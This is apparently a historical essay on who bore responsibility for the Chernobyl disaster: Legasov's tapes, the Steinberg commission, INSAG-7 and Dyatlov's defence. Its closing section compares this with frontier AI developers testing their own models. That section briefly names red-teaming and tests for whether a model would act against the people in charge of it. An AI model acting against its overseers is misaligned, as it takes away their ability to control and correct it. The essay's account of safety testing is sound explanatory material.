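| Anatoly Dyatlov | Deputy chief engineer, in charge of the test | 10 years |
| Boris Rogozhkin | Head of the station's night shift | 5 years |
| Alexander Kovalenko | Head of the reactor workshop | 3 years |
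| Yuri Laushkin | State inspector at the station | 2 years |

Alexander Akimov, the shift foreman, and Leonid Toptunov, the operator at the reactor controls, had died of radiation sickness in May 1986. Akimov had left a note in hospital saying that he was supposed to stop the reactor before the steam valves closed, but that nobody told him when they would close. Dyatlov testified to the government commission that Toptunov had not carried out the order to stop the reactor in time, and nobody could question Toptunov or Akimov about it.

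None of the defendants came from Minsredmash, NIKIET or the Kurchatov Institute. Laushkin was the only one from a body that had approved the design, but he was a local inspector who had played no part in the approval. The four officials dismissed in July 1986 did not stand trial.

Soviet experts first acknowledged the positive scram effect at an IAEA conference on nuclear power in Vienna, which opened on 28 September 1987. The court had sentenced the station's staff two months earlier.

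## Legasov's testimony, 1986 to 1988

Valery Legasov presented the official account of the accident in Vienna. A year later, around the time Soviet experts admitted abroad that the RBMK's shutdown rods could add reactivity, he was recording his own account. In private he blamed the planners, the ministries, the designers and, much more gently, Aleksandrov. As Aleksandrov's first deputy at the Kurchatov Institute, Legasov knew the institute from the inside and had reasons to protect it.

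### What he saw and what he heard

Legasov, born in 1936, was an inorganic chemist known for his work on compounds of the noble gases. He came to the institute in 1962, became a full member of the Academy in 1981 and first deputy director in 1983. His own department separated isotopes and dealt with nuclear fuel and waste. In an interview with the Belarusian writer Ales Adamovich, transcribed and translated as *Tape 5 Side A* (2020), Legasov guesses that Aleksandrov put him in charge of the institute's resources because his department was the smallest and he was not greedy for a larger share.

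The interview begins in *Tape 4 Side B* (2020), where Legasov calls himself an external observer of reactor design. He listened at board meetings while the reactor specialists argued. He also said he had worked in nuclear energy for 15 years, so he would have started in about 1972, after the ministries had chosen the RBMK. His account of the 1960s therefore came from colleagues.

On 26 April 1986 Legasov was listening to a speech by Slavsky, who mentioned in passing that something had happened at Chernobyl. During the break Legasov learned from Meshkov that he was on the government commission. He did not know the reactor's design in enough detail, so he hurried to the institute to collect drawings and reactor specialists. That evening in Pripyat, the town beside the station, Shcherbina told Meshkov to find the cause of the accident and Legasov to propose ways of containing it. Legasov did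 not investigate the explosion.

Legasov witnessed the clean-up and the commission's arguments first-hand. On the first night the commission debated whether to evacuate Pripyat. The health ministry's rules allowed an evacuation if people might receive 25 rem and required one at 75, but readings in the town still suggested doses below 10. The medical officials objected to evacuating. Legasov and Sidorenko, a reactor specialist who was by then an official of the inspectorate, expected radiation levels to rise, and Shcherbina sided with them. The doctors signed the evacuation decision the next morning.

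Legasov told Adamovich that he had understood the evacuation was permanent but had advised Shcherbina to leave its length open, because people would otherwise take too long to pack. He also called his own proposal to cool the wreck with liquid nitrogen stupid. He had assumed that the walls of the reactor shaft were intact, but the nitrogen leaked away through the gaps. In *Tape 2 Side A* (2019) he describes army units in which only the commander had a dosimeter, and one commander who recorded higher doses for soldiers who worked well. There is good reason to believe these details, because they reflect badly on the official record and the first two embarrassed Legasov.

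Legasov's second-hand stories are less exact. He said a welder at the Kola station had filled a joint in the main pipeline with electrodes to earn a bonus, and that only a miracle prevented a disaster. This was probably the faulty valve weld that Aleksandrov described to Beletskaya in less dramatic terms.

### The texts and their dates

Legasov left several kinds of text, which differ in how freely he could speak.

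| Text | Date | Circumstances | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks to the Politburo | 3 July 1986 | Spoken in front of Gorbachev and Slavsky | Close to the events, but only excerpts are available |
| Soviet report for the Vienna meeting | August 1986 | Joint work, with the party leadership's approval | Rich in data; poor evidence of his own opinions |
| Article in *Pravda*; interviews with the magazines *Novy Mir* and *Yunost* | 5 October 1987 for the article; 1987 to 1988 for the interviews | For the Soviet public | Show what he was prepared to say openly |
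| Dictated memoir | 1987, at least in part | Alone with a tape recorder | His own words, with gaps |
| Dictated notes for an article in *Scientific American* | Probably autumn 1987 or later | Instructions to three colleagues | His most orderly account, but a draft for foreign readers |
| Interview with Adamovich | After July 1987 | During an illness; he asked Adamovich not to publish it yet | His frankest account; many questions are inaudible |
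| Extracts from the memoir in *Pravda* | 20 May 1988 | Published after his death | Editors chose the passages |

Some of these dates come from the recordings. In the last part of the memoir, Legasov mentions robots that the institute built in the summer of 1987. He told Adamovich that the court had already convicted the station's staff, which it did on 29 July. In the notes for the article, he refers to a recent accident in Brazil involving medical radioactive material, presumably the Goiânia accident of September 1987.

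*The Legasov Tapes*, a Santa Clara University catalogue entry, names Yury Timofeyev as the publisher of the English translations, which volunteers put online in 2019 and 2020. The transcripts mark several stretches of tape as erased, without explaining who erased them or why. At one point Adamovich offers to turn off his recorder before Legasov describes a conversation with Gorbachev. A shorter version, *About the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant*, also circulates under Legasov's name. It is a machine translation of a Russian text, which the blogger who posted it describes as an abridgement from *Pravda*.

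Legasov's testimony is a weak source for technical figures. In his notes (*Tape 4 Side A*, 2019), he estimates that 2,400 tonnes of graphite burning at a tonne an hour would have lasted 2,400 hours. Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions*, which summarises the *Pravda* extracts, gives 240 hours. He also gives 14 July as the date of a Politburo discussion of the accident that seems to be the one held on 3 July. Such slips matter little to his account of how people behaved.

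The 2019 television series *Chernobyl* made famous a courtroom speech in which Legasov's character says that control rods act like the brakes on a car. American Rhetoric's *Valery Legasov Explains in Court How an RBMK Reactor Works* prints the scene. A scriptwriter invented the speech, and the tapes in the series are also fictional. The real Legasov did not testify at the trial.

### The lost decade and the missing containment

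Legasov traced the disaster to about 1960. The Soviet Union had built the first nuclear power station but then, he said, stopped developing the industry for ten years because planners expected coal from the Donbass to last. When they saw their mistake, the European part of the country, which had 80 per cent of the people and industry, needed reactors quickly.

He thought every dangerous plant should have three layers of protection:

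1. equipment as reliable as engineers can make it;
2. operation as reliable as training and discipline can make it;
3. a sealed enclosure, because the first two will sometimes fail.

Soviet planners left out the containment because it made a station 25 to 30 per cent more expensive, and Gosplan's fixed budget would have paid for fewer stations. Legasov called the energy leaders of the 1960s "the main criminals". He named Slavsky, the power minister Pyotr Neporozhny, and Nikolai Baybakov of Gosplan, though he said Baybakov had relied on the two ministers' advice.

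Legasov argued that the lack of a containment rule also made the RBMK possible, because a reactor of that size would not fit inside any containment. Slavsky's ministry had run similar reactors safely for the military, with inspectors checking every part and specially trained crews. It then passed the type to civilian stations that did not have simulators. Practice changed only when Finland, which was buying a Soviet VVER for its station at Loviisa, insisted on a containment.

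Other evidence confirms the planners' hesitation and the shortage of pressure vessels. But the Steinberg commission left open how much a containment would have helped at Chernobyl, and no containment would have prevented the power surge. Legasov's main thesis explains the scale of the accident, which the Politburo had already agreed to blame on the design. It also attributes the worst decision to ministers and planners outside his institute.

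### The designers' mistakes

Legasov was harsher than the Politburo about NIKIET, the chief designer. He told Adamovich that the RBMK's designers had made at least three grave mistakes and should perhaps answer for them in court.

Legasov said a reactor needs two shutdown systems that work by different physical means, one of them outside the operators' control, but the RBMK had only one system. The designers answered that it had 211 rods and therefore 211 systems, and he called this rubbish. The positive scram effect supports him, because having many rods did not protect against a fault they all shared. His claim that all the rods would stay up if the operator were killed weakened his case, because automatic signals could also trigger a scram.

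Legasov said that reactivity had multiplied 13 times a second, while a control rod took five or six seconds to descend. Full insertion took 18 seconds, so the defect was worse than he said.

Legasov wanted the reactor's protections fitted with locks, so that staff could switch them off only if two or three people turned their keys together, as in missile complexes. This was a sensible precaution, but it was less relevant to the accident than he thought, because the rules had allowed most of the disconnections.

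Legasov was more forgiving about the physics of the RBMK, which was the Kurchatov Institute's responsibility. He writes in his notes that the positive reactivity coefficient had surprised the physicists, who had worked in a hurry and knew too little. Its size may have surprised them, but the Steinberg commission found that the designers had expected it to be positive, and Legasov himself had told the Politburo that the reactor's weak spot had long been known.

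He also avoided saying what set off the explosion. In the notes he says that specialists still disagreed about how the reactivity was added, and that the details mattered little because the reactor allowed it to be added in several ways. Neither the notes nor the surviving part of the interview describes the positive scram effect, although Soviet experts had probably acknowledged it publicly by then.

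### Instructions and outside review

According to Legasov's memoir in *Pravda*, the nuclear organisations believed that better-qualified staff and more detailed instructions would solve their safety problems. As an example, Nuclear Engineering International reports, he cited transcripts he kept in his safe of the operators' conversations from the night before the accident. They showed the operators planning steps that someone had crossed out in the manual, and an operator had to guess what the crossing-out meant.

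Later findings about the operating reactivity margin strongly support this criticism. Legasov added that the repairs after the accident could create new confusion. The stations received new instruments and rules at different times, so a shift manager who moved to another unit might expect it to behave like the previous one.

Legasov also noted in his memoir that the inspectorate had representatives at the Chernobyl station but nobody told them about the test, which fits the 1992 record. He wrote that no Soviet organisation could competently analyse the risks of nuclear power, and that reactor specialists resented outsiders who tried.

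Legasov told Adamovich how the institute discouraged such criticism. Sidorenko, who ran its reactor department, had argued in a doctoral thesis and a book that no station should operate without a containment. His own staff made his position intolerable, and he left. The institute came under Minsredmash, which paid bonuses, and a scientist on 180 roubles could not easily give up a bonus of 100. A scientist who complained about containments might also be unable to publish or get his degree.

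Legasov does not name any scientist who lost a bonus, and his explanation may be too simple, since some colleagues, such as Feinberg, sincerely believed in the RBMK. But he had managed the institute's resources and knew how its staff were paid. His account shows why the scientific supervisor's approval was a weaker check than it appeared.

### What he wanted to change

Legasov's proposals went well beyond repairs to the RBMK.

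- **A second shutdown system.** It would inject a neutron-absorbing gas. The designers accepted it reluctantly, he said, and put it off until the 1990s while they tried to make the rods faster. He complained that this had wasted a year.
- **Protection for the 28 reactors without containments.** Fourteen were RBMKs and 14 were VVERs. Building shells over them was impractical, so he wanted engineers to find other ways of confining a release.
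- **A rival centre of expertise.** He blamed the continuing problems on one institution's monopoly. The Politburo had decided to create a nuclear organisation in the Academy, but he said that Evgeny Velikhov, a leading physicist there, was in no hurry to build it up.
- **International inspection.** An accident could harm neighbouring countries, so countries should check the safety of one another's plants.
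- **Better warning of the public.** He wanted rings of automatic radiation alarms around each station, and simple leaflets for residents. In the first days of the accident the country had thick expert books on radiation but almost nothing that told people what to do.
- **Safer reactors.** He wanted the new designs, and the rest of the fuel cycle, ready within 15 to 20 years.

Legasov did not oppose nuclear power. He argued that coal also contains radioactive elements and that burning more of it would spread more radioactivity than nuclear stations did in normal operation.

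Legasov's judgement was at its best on the gas system, since a shutdown that did not use the rods would not have shared their defect. His forecasts were less reliable. He told Adamovich that, unless the authorities acted, the next nuclear accidents would be at the Armenian, Leningrad and Kozloduy stations, and that Leningrad would certainly explode. None of the three has exploded.

### Criticism of Aleksandrov, and loyalty

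Legasov owed his post to Aleksandrov and kept working under him after the accident, as his first deputy on the Academy's council for Chernobyl. The two also worked together by telephone during the emergency. Legasov's *Tape 5 Side B* (2020) credits Aleksandrov and one of Legasov's former students with choosing dolomite, one of the materials helicopters dropped on the wrecked reactor.

Legasov said that Aleksandrov had fought hard against stations without containments, and that documents could prove it. Aleksandrov then gave way to Gosplan and the power ministry, on condition that the stations followed every regulation strictly. For the next 20 years he pressed the leadership for better equipment and military-style inspection. Legasov concluded that Aleksandrov's only fault was that he "didn't want to die for this philosophy".

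If Legasov's account is accurate, Aleksandrov knowingly accepted strict rules in place of a physical barrier. That would also explain why his warnings before the accident were about careless operators and bad welds. No document supporting Legasov's account of the fight has turned up in the sources on Aleksandrov's career.

Legasov went further and told Adamovich that Aleksandrov had "nothing to do with the design of the RBMK reactor at all". This is hard to accept, since Aleksandrov was its scientific supervisor. Legasov may have meant only that NIKIET drew up the engineering design. Legasov said little about the supervisor's duties beyond admitting to the Politburo that he and his colleagues had failed to monitor the reactor.

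Legasov also offered the best explanation so far of the remark about Red Square. When Adamovich asked whether Aleksandrov had said the RBMK could stand there, Legasov replied that this was a mistake and that Aleksandrov had been talking about the AST, a different type of reactor, designed to heat cities. The answer is plausible because the institute did want such reactors close to towns. The samovar comparison may have come from someone else, since Legasov attributes it to a station director in the *Pravda* memoir. Later writers may have combined the two remarks and credited both to Aleksandrov.

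### How far to trust him

Legasov's lack of training in reactor physics is a reasonable objection to his technical claims. He made some errors, and the IAEA and Steinberg reports are better guides to the reactor. But the objection hardly affects his evidence about the institute, because he did not need that training to see who received bonuses, which proposals the designers delayed, or who felt free to criticise a ministry.

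His earlier public statements are a more serious problem. Three months before the accident, he co-wrote an article for *Soviet Life*, a magazine for American readers, which claimed that no Soviet nuclear accident had seriously endangered staff. In July 1986, according to the National Security Archive translation, he told the Politburo that the RBMK had no protection system, no dosimetry system and no containment. He therefore knew that the account he later presented in Vienna, which put most of the blame on the operators, was incomplete.

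Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues list Legasov among the Vienna report's 22 expert authors, and name the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET among the suppliers of material. Legasov told Adamovich that the Central Committee had removed a phrase admitting that the liquid nitrogen was ineffective. In the surviving interview he does not claim that it removed anything about the control rods, but since it cut such a small admission, it would probably have examined larger ones closely.

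Despite its omissions, the report by Legasov's delegation contained evidence that helped others overturn its conclusions. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that his commission began with the data given to the IAEA in August 1986, because NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the reactor's recorded readings.

Legasov never fully abandoned the official version of the accident. In his notes for *Scientific American* he calls the operators' mistakes "monstrous" and their punishment correct, though he says the mistakes were not the main cause. He also instructed three colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Vienna report, and wanted one of them to write that the Soviet Union had from the beginning concealed nothing.

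His opinion of the RBMK also changed. In the memoir he says that engineers considered it uneconomical but fairly safe, although he was uneasy about its protection. In the interview he says that it cost about the same as a VVER, that operators whispered about how hard it was to control, and that he had always found its flaws monstrous. The memoir is the safer source for his views before 1986, because by the time of the interview he had been through the accident, the Politburo meeting and a year of arguments with the designers.

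### His last year and death

Despite Legasov's standing abroad, the members of the Kurchatov Institute voted in the spring of 1987 against giving him a seat on its scientific and technical council. Aleksandrov had urged him to stand. Legasov told Adamovich that the RBMK's designers and his own colleagues would tear him to pieces if they heard him. He said they thought he did not understand reactor safety and were pursuing him "with such terrible force". The vote alone does not show whether his colleagues objected to his views on safety, to a chemist's authority over physicists or to his manner.

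Legasov was also trying to reform chemical research, but his plan for a council to direct it failed on 26 April 1988. He took his own life the next day, at 51. Officials announced his death on 29 April without giving a cause.

Sources in the Soviet nuclear industry soon told Nuclear Engineering International that domestic problems had played a part in Legasov's death, while the magazine thought the date, a day after the second anniversary of the explosion, was clearly significant. Others have suggested a protest about nuclear safety, the effects of radiation on his health, or despair over his blocked reforms. These are conjectures, and his recordings cannot settle them. He seems to have made the last recording months before he died, and he was using the recordings to plan an article and brief a writer.

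*Pravda* printed its extracts from the memoir on 20 May. Soviet readers could now learn from the institute's former first deputy director that the designers had recognised problems in the reactor's protection before the accident and had been slow to correct them. The Steinberg commission did not begin work until 1990.

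## The dispute over responsibility since 1990

In 1989 Nikolai Steinberg told Vadim Malyshev, the head of the Soviet nuclear inspectorate, that he and his colleagues had information contradicting the account of the accident that Legasov had presented in Vienna. Before joining the inspectorate, Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl, in charge of restarting its surviving reactors. The scale of the repairs to the other RBMKs had made him suspect that the official explanation was false. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled that Malyshev agreed to a new inquiry but warned that it could have serious political consequences.

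### The Steinberg commission

The inspectorate set up the six-member commission on 27 February 1990. It examined whether the reactor's design had met the safety rules in force when it was built, and whether the staff had followed their instructions. It also tried to establish why a whole shift, rather than one careless person, had acted in ways that led to disaster. Psychologists had found the Chernobyl staff no better or worse than staff at other stations.

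After NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over their records, the deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let Steinberg's team use the evidence from the criminal case. The court kept this evidence in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

Many specialists helped the commission anyway. Steinberg said that most of the important research on the accident came from people working under Minsredmash, the ministry that ran both institutes, and Kurchatov employees were among them. According to Steinberg, their institute had reviewed 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and accepted only one, in which the descending control rods added reactivity. The institute then prepared the Vienna report, which did not mention this explanation.

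Steinberg gave those dates about three decades later. In 1991 his commission had said only that the institute wrote its analysis some time after the Vienna report. It also found that reports on the reactor's defects had reached the government by early June 1986, so the Soviet side knew of serious design faults before the Vienna meeting, whichever dating is right.

The commission faulted all the responsible bodies in its verdict, which the IAEA published in translation. It found that the safety rules had been in force for more than ten years before the accident, but the chief designer, the general designer and the scientific supervisor had taken no effective measures to bring the RBMK into line with them. The ministries and regulators had been just as lax, and no one had adapted the design to the new safety provisions of 1982.

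The commission also listed four staff breaches of the rules but judged that three had not caused the accident. The extra water flowing through some pumps had, if anything, slowed the runaway. Only the low reactivity margin remained a serious charge.

Even this charge had limits, because the commission described how the same accident could have happened without any mistake by the staff. In its example, a reactor was running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon build-up could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods. Any attempt to shut the reactor down, manual or automatic, could then have repeated the events of 26 April.

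It is therefore surprising that the commission's opening summary describes the accident as "initiated by erroneous actions on the part of the operating personnel" and says a faulty design made the consequences far worse. Gorbachev had divided the blame in almost the same way in July 1986. The summary may have been a compromise. Steinberg recalled that Georgy Kopchinsky, a senior government official who quietly helped him, often restrained his outbursts because the commission was contradicting the government's position abroad.

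### The Abagyan group and INSAG-7

A second group of Soviet experts, led by Armen Abagyan, reported in 1991. Abagyan directed VNIIAES, the power ministry's institute for nuclear plant operation. The managers of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute signed the report. According to Steinberg, its conclusions did not differ in principle from those of his own commission, so the bodies responsible for the reactor's safety had agreed on the causes by 1991.

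Anatoly Dyatlov, who had directed the test at Unit 4, criticised the Abagyan report in a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International. He quoted its statement that the reactor's characteristics had "ensured safety for the entire list of design accidents" and replied that the list was incomplete. The designers had never analysed a runaway like the one in 1986, so the statement could be true and still mislead. The report's signatories could therefore accept the technical explanation of the accident while still defending the original safety case.

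In 1992 the IAEA's advisory group published INSAG-7, with both Soviet reports as annexes. The group found that "safety culture" had been lacking in the bodies that designed and regulated the reactors as well as at the station. It had begun to use the term in 1986 for the attitudes and practices that make safety a priority throughout an organisation.

- **Independent review.** The group thought the RBMK should have received far more analysis from people outside the project. Such a review would "surely" have exposed the design faults. Together with a requirement for independent approval of changes, it would have gone a long way towards preventing the accident.
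- **Regulation.** The inspectorate had not been independent and could not resist the pressure to produce electricity. It had been ineffective at analysing designs, setting requirements for training and enforcing the rules.
- **Operators.** The group withdrew several accusations but still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". It objected most strongly to their changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for.

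The group stated that it did not retract INSAG-1. It had changed the balance of blame but stood by its other conclusions from 1986. It also called the designers' long failure to correct a known fault in the rods "reprehensible". In its own chapters, it criticised the chief designer by title for this failure but did not mention the scientific supervisor. Only the Soviet annexes describe what the Kurchatov Institute knew.

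### Dyatlov and the designers

Dyatlov had received a radiation dose of about 600 rem in the accident. He left prison in October 1990 on health grounds and set out his defence the following year in Nuclear Engineering International. He called the design "the sole reason" for the accident.

He argued that operators will always make mistakes, so a reactor's protection has to cope with them. The Soviet rules required this, yet at Chernobyl no alarm sounded before the shutdown. He said that the control room was quiet and that a foreman ordered the shutdown button pressed because the test was over. In his view, pressing it earlier would only have caused the explosion sooner.

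Dyatlov admitted that his staff had overlooked the fall in the reactivity margin, but he pointed out that the instructions had not explained the margin's importance for the shutdown system and that no instrument could show it while conditions were changing.

In 1995 he tried to calculate how much the mistake had mattered. A change of 25 rods in the margin altered the void effect, the reactivity added by losing all the water, by 0.5 per cent. The margin had fallen from the permitted 15 rods to about 8, so the operators had added 7/25 × 0.5, or 0.14 per cent, to a void effect of 2.5 to 3 per cent. By this reckoning, they had increased it by only about a twentieth in a reactor that was already dangerous.

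The calculation is useful, but it leaves out the effect of the margin on the shutdown rods. The Steinberg commission cited later research on what happened when the rods started to descend:

- with a margin of about 30 rods, they strongly reduced reactivity;
- with about 15, they removed less than one beta in the first six seconds;
- with 7, they added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

The fall from 15 rods to 8 could thus turn a weak shutdown system into one that started a runaway. The broken rule mattered much more than Dyatlov's figure implies. This also strengthens the case against the designers, who had not explained to the staff why the rule was important.

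The designers considered the operators' violations critical. Their case is strongest on the 15-rod limit, which the unit broke on both days. INSAG-7 supports them on another point, finding that the staff had positioned the rods in a way that would have weakened the emergency protection even if the rods had been properly designed.

Dyatlov quotes Dollezhal, the chief designer, as saying that special absorbers kept the void effect under control, that the operating instructions strictly specified them, and that removing them would make the reactor uncontrollable. Dyatlov answered that the instructions contained no such requirement. If Dyatlov was right, Dollezhal was blaming the operators for breaking a rule they had not been given. Unit 4 had one additional absorber left among 1,659 fuel assemblies, and NIKIET itself had managed the core using its own calculations.

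Dyatlov was less convincing about the test. He said he had set the original minimum of 700 megawatts because a separate check of the safety valves needed a lot of steam, and that 200 megawatts was enough for the turbine test. The regulations allowed operation at 200 megawatts, but his explanation does not answer the advisory group's objection that he changed a written test programme without stopping to have the change reviewed.

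Dyatlov also accused the advisory group of protecting its first report. He wrote that three of its expert advisers, Abagyan, Sidorenko and Yuri Cherkashov, were senior figures in the Soviet nuclear industry who had ignored earlier warnings. His account of Sidorenko fits poorly with Legasov's, in which Sidorenko had damaged his own career by demanding containments. Dyatlov had a strong personal interest in the dispute, but he praised the group for publishing the Soviet annexes and considered their facts accurate.

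### Aleksandrov and his institute

Aleksandrov discussed Chernobyl in interviews before his death in 1994, and Gagarinsky reprints some of his words from a 2002 book. Aleksandrov called the accident a tragedy of his own life that he felt every second. He said the news of what people had done at the station nearly killed him, and that he decided at once to resign as president of the Academy, although colleagues tried to stop him. He saw it as his duty to spend his remaining strength on improving the reactor.

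But he did not accept personal guilt. He said that answering for the development of nuclear power and answering for the Chernobyl disaster were "different things", and he expected this remark to bring more abuse on his "old, bald head". He still believed that nuclear stations were safer than coal-fired ones if their staff followed all the rules.

There is a fair argument for the distinction, since dozens of organisations built and ran the reactors, and the head of a scientific programme cannot answer for every decision at a distant power station. Nobody had asked his institute to approve the test. But Aleksandrov left out his more specific responsibility as scientific supervisor, which covered the physics of this particular reactor and the approval of its safety report. The physics included the void coefficient, which the operators had not chosen.

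In 2023 Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, and Gennady Krasnikov, president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, defended Aleksandrov in their joint foreword to Gagarinsky's article. They wrote that his critics had persecuted him over an "imaginary" guilt because he personified Soviet science. They described Chernobyl as an ideological bomb under the Soviet Union and blamed a "post-Chernobyl hysteria" for the attacks on him. They did not discuss the reactor's design. Soviet politicians and the press may well have treated Aleksandrov unfairly, but that does not settle whether his institute should have corrected the reactor.

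Gagarinsky blamed the design errors on haste, mentioned several fairly serious incidents in the 1970s, and wrote that the reactor's physical characteristics determined the catastrophic runaway. He called technical defects a delayed form of human error, caused by the mistakes or ignorance of the people who designed the equipment. He did not name these people, but his reasoning applies to the scientific supervisor as much as to the chief designer.

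Writers outside the industry have tended to shift blame away from the operators. In 1993 James Varley, the editor of Nuclear Engineering International, concluded that it was unfair to blame the staff. Michael Long, who interviewed Steinberg for the magazine, wrote that Soviet representatives had made scapegoats of them. The historian David Marples reported that Kurchatov scientists were worried, which concerns what the institute knew, not who designed the faulty parts or who could have taken the reactors out of service.

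### Who caused the defects

NIKIET, the chief designer, designed the control rods, so it was directly responsible for the positive scram effect. It shared responsibility for the void coefficient with the Kurchatov Institute, because NIKIET designed the core and the institute was responsible for its physics.

Steinberg thought that economics took priority over safety whenever the two conflicted. Besides the shortage of pressure vessels, he pointed to the larger motive of using nuclear electricity to free Siberian oil and gas for export. These pressures explain why the country chose the RBMK, but not the shape of the rods, which a designer could have changed without giving up the reactor.

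### Who knew

The IAEA's translation of the Steinberg report contains most of the evidence on what officials and engineers knew before 1986.

| Date | What they learned or proposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 1973 | At Leningrad Unit 1 the measured void effect rose from −0.22 to +5.1 beta as staff removed absorbers and the fuel burned | The industry enriched the fuel slightly more, but the effect in later units still approached 5 beta |
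| November 1975 | A fuel channel burst at Leningrad Unit 1, where staff had been running with a margin well below 15 rods | The official cause was a manufacturing defect, and other stations did not learn the real ones |
| May 1976 | The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system | No RBMK had one before the Chernobyl accident |
| February 1977 | NIKIET proposed that the short rods should enter from below in an emergency | Most units, including Chernobyl 4, did not adopt this |
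| 1980 | A NIKIET study found that a falling margin made the void coefficient more positive | The designers used the study for later units at Chernobyl but did not warn the operators |
| November to December 1983 | Engineers measured the positive scram effect at Ignalina 1 and Chernobyl 4 | The start-up commissions proposed remedies, but nobody carried them out |
| 1984 | NIKIET told the stations that it intended to let operators raise no more than 150 rods fully | The limit did not enter the operating rules |

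The 1983 measurement was made on the reactor that later exploded, shortly before it entered service. Alexei Lukashevich writes in *The Chernobyl Accident* (2026) that the descending rods at Unit 4 added reactivity for five seconds.

After these measurements the Kurchatov Institute warned that if one turbine stopped and the reactor's power fell by half, xenon would reduce the margin and distort the power distribution. An emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. The institute expected that a fuller analysis would reveal "other dangerous situations". It recommended new rods, a careful study of accidents and, until these were ready, a limit on the number of rods that operators could raise fully. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the Chernobyl accident.

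This record is both the institute's best defence and the strongest evidence against it. Its staff had recognised the need for a faster shutdown system ten years before the accident and had described the rod defect accurately, so they could not later claim that the problem was beyond the science of the time.

An engineer could know of an effect without realising that it could destroy a reactor. The commission thought the designers had never calculated the consequences and did not understand that they could be disastrous. According to the IAEA's advisory group, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Even Dyatlov wrote that the two institutes probably lacked "a clear notion" of the danger, since their inaction would otherwise be hard to explain.

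Dyatlov was less generous in 1995, when he named two people at the Kurchatov Institute. He wrote that V. Ivanov had calculated the true void effect several years before the accident, but that the administration did not believe him. He also wrote that a man named Volkov had spoken out and that his superiors had retired him on a disability pension. This is probably the same Volkov who led the institute's RBMK safety group. Dyatlov cites no document for either story, though measurements did confirm the large void effect.

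Operators had seen signs of the defect as well. After some emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations, alarms had warned that the power was too high or rising too fast. The detectors connected to the recorders were too slow to register the brief power surges, so the staff assumed the alarms were false. The institutes could explain the surges but had not told the staff.

### Who could have stopped the reactors

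The Ministry of Power had the authority to shut down its stations, and Minsredmash could have demanded changes to the reactor. The inspectorate should have been able to refuse Unit 4 permission to start, but it was not independent enough to do so.

The scientific supervisor did not need to close any station to make it safer. The Kurchatov Institute's recommendation to limit the number of fully raised rods called for a change to operating procedures that the institute itself had issued. It may have needed the agreement of the chief designer, NIKIET, but NIKIET was proposing such a limit too. The advisory group's best explanation for the failure to impose the limit was that people had apparently forgotten the matter.

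By the commission's calculation, NIKIET's version of the limit would still have let the margin fall to between three and five rods, far below the existing minimum of 15. For a change to be useful, operators had to learn from it that the minimum protected the shutdown system, which would work only if they kept enough rods partly inserted.

Aleksandrov could also have imposed binding decisions on the ministries through the interdepartmental council, which he chaired while directing the Kurchatov Institute. On 28 December 1984 the council approved proposals to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its expert commissions had overlooked some of the characteristics that caused the accident 16 months later. When the council made this decision, the institute had already warned about the control rods or was about to do so.

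The Steinberg commission attributed the warning to the institute without naming Aleksandrov, who was 81 and also running the Academy, so he may not have read it. That would make him less guilty of ignoring a known danger, but it would not excuse how he organised his work, because he had accepted posts that required him to know about such warnings and gave him the power to act on them.

All the operators could do on the night of the accident was shut down their own reactor, and by the end of the test, doing so set off the explosion. Their last good opportunity to shut it down came earlier, after its power fell at 00:28. The commission thought this fall and the attempt to raise the power again were largely to blame for the tragic consequences. But because the staff's instructions contradicted one another, it did not reach a final judgement on whether they had acted correctly.

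### Forty years later

The account of 1986 has survived even among specialists. Lukashevich, a deputy director of the Sosny nuclear research institute in Belarus, published an article in April 2026 for the fortieth anniversary. He writes that the RBMK's design departed substantially from the safety rules, that nobody had justified the departures, and that the real causes of the 1975 Leningrad accident lay in the reactor's construction. He also quotes at length from Dyatlov's book.

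However, Lukashevich's account of the night of the test repeats parts of the first Soviet explanation. He writes that an operator forgot to reset a controller and that the staff made the accident inevitable by blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbine. The IAEA's advisory group had abandoned both points in 1992. Steinberg suggested that such claims last because the Vienna account reached the whole world while people were still frightened, whereas INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists. He also said that no employee of the organisations responsible for the RBMK had ever apologised for the harm it caused.

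Russian reactor projects still have a scientific supervisor. For the VVER, it is the Kurchatov Institute, which works alongside a chief designer and a general designer.

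## How frontier AI developers judge the safety of their own models, 2023 to 2026

One Soviet institute designed the RBMK and another had to approve its physics. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do both jobs for their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide which dangers to test a model for, run most of the tests, interpret the results and choose whether to release the model.

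An AI model picks up its abilities in training, as computers adjust billions of numbers to fit vast amounts of text and other data. Nobody writes the abilities in, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Developers look mainly at whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into well-protected computer systems, greatly speed up AI research, or act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. They usually publish a system card with each new model, describing their tests and their judgement of the risks.

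### From threshold to release

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and the company calls its thresholds for dangerous capabilities "critical capability levels". The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, though California and New York have since passed laws requiring such frameworks.

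The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The company writes thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability, and the safeguards that go with them.
2. Its staff test the model. They set it problems with known answers, ask specialists to try it on harder tasks, and attempt to trick it into misbehaving, which the industry calls red-teaming.
3. They judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as automatic filters on questions and answers, limits on who may use certain abilities, and stronger protection against theft.
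5. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If they release the model, the company publishes the system card.

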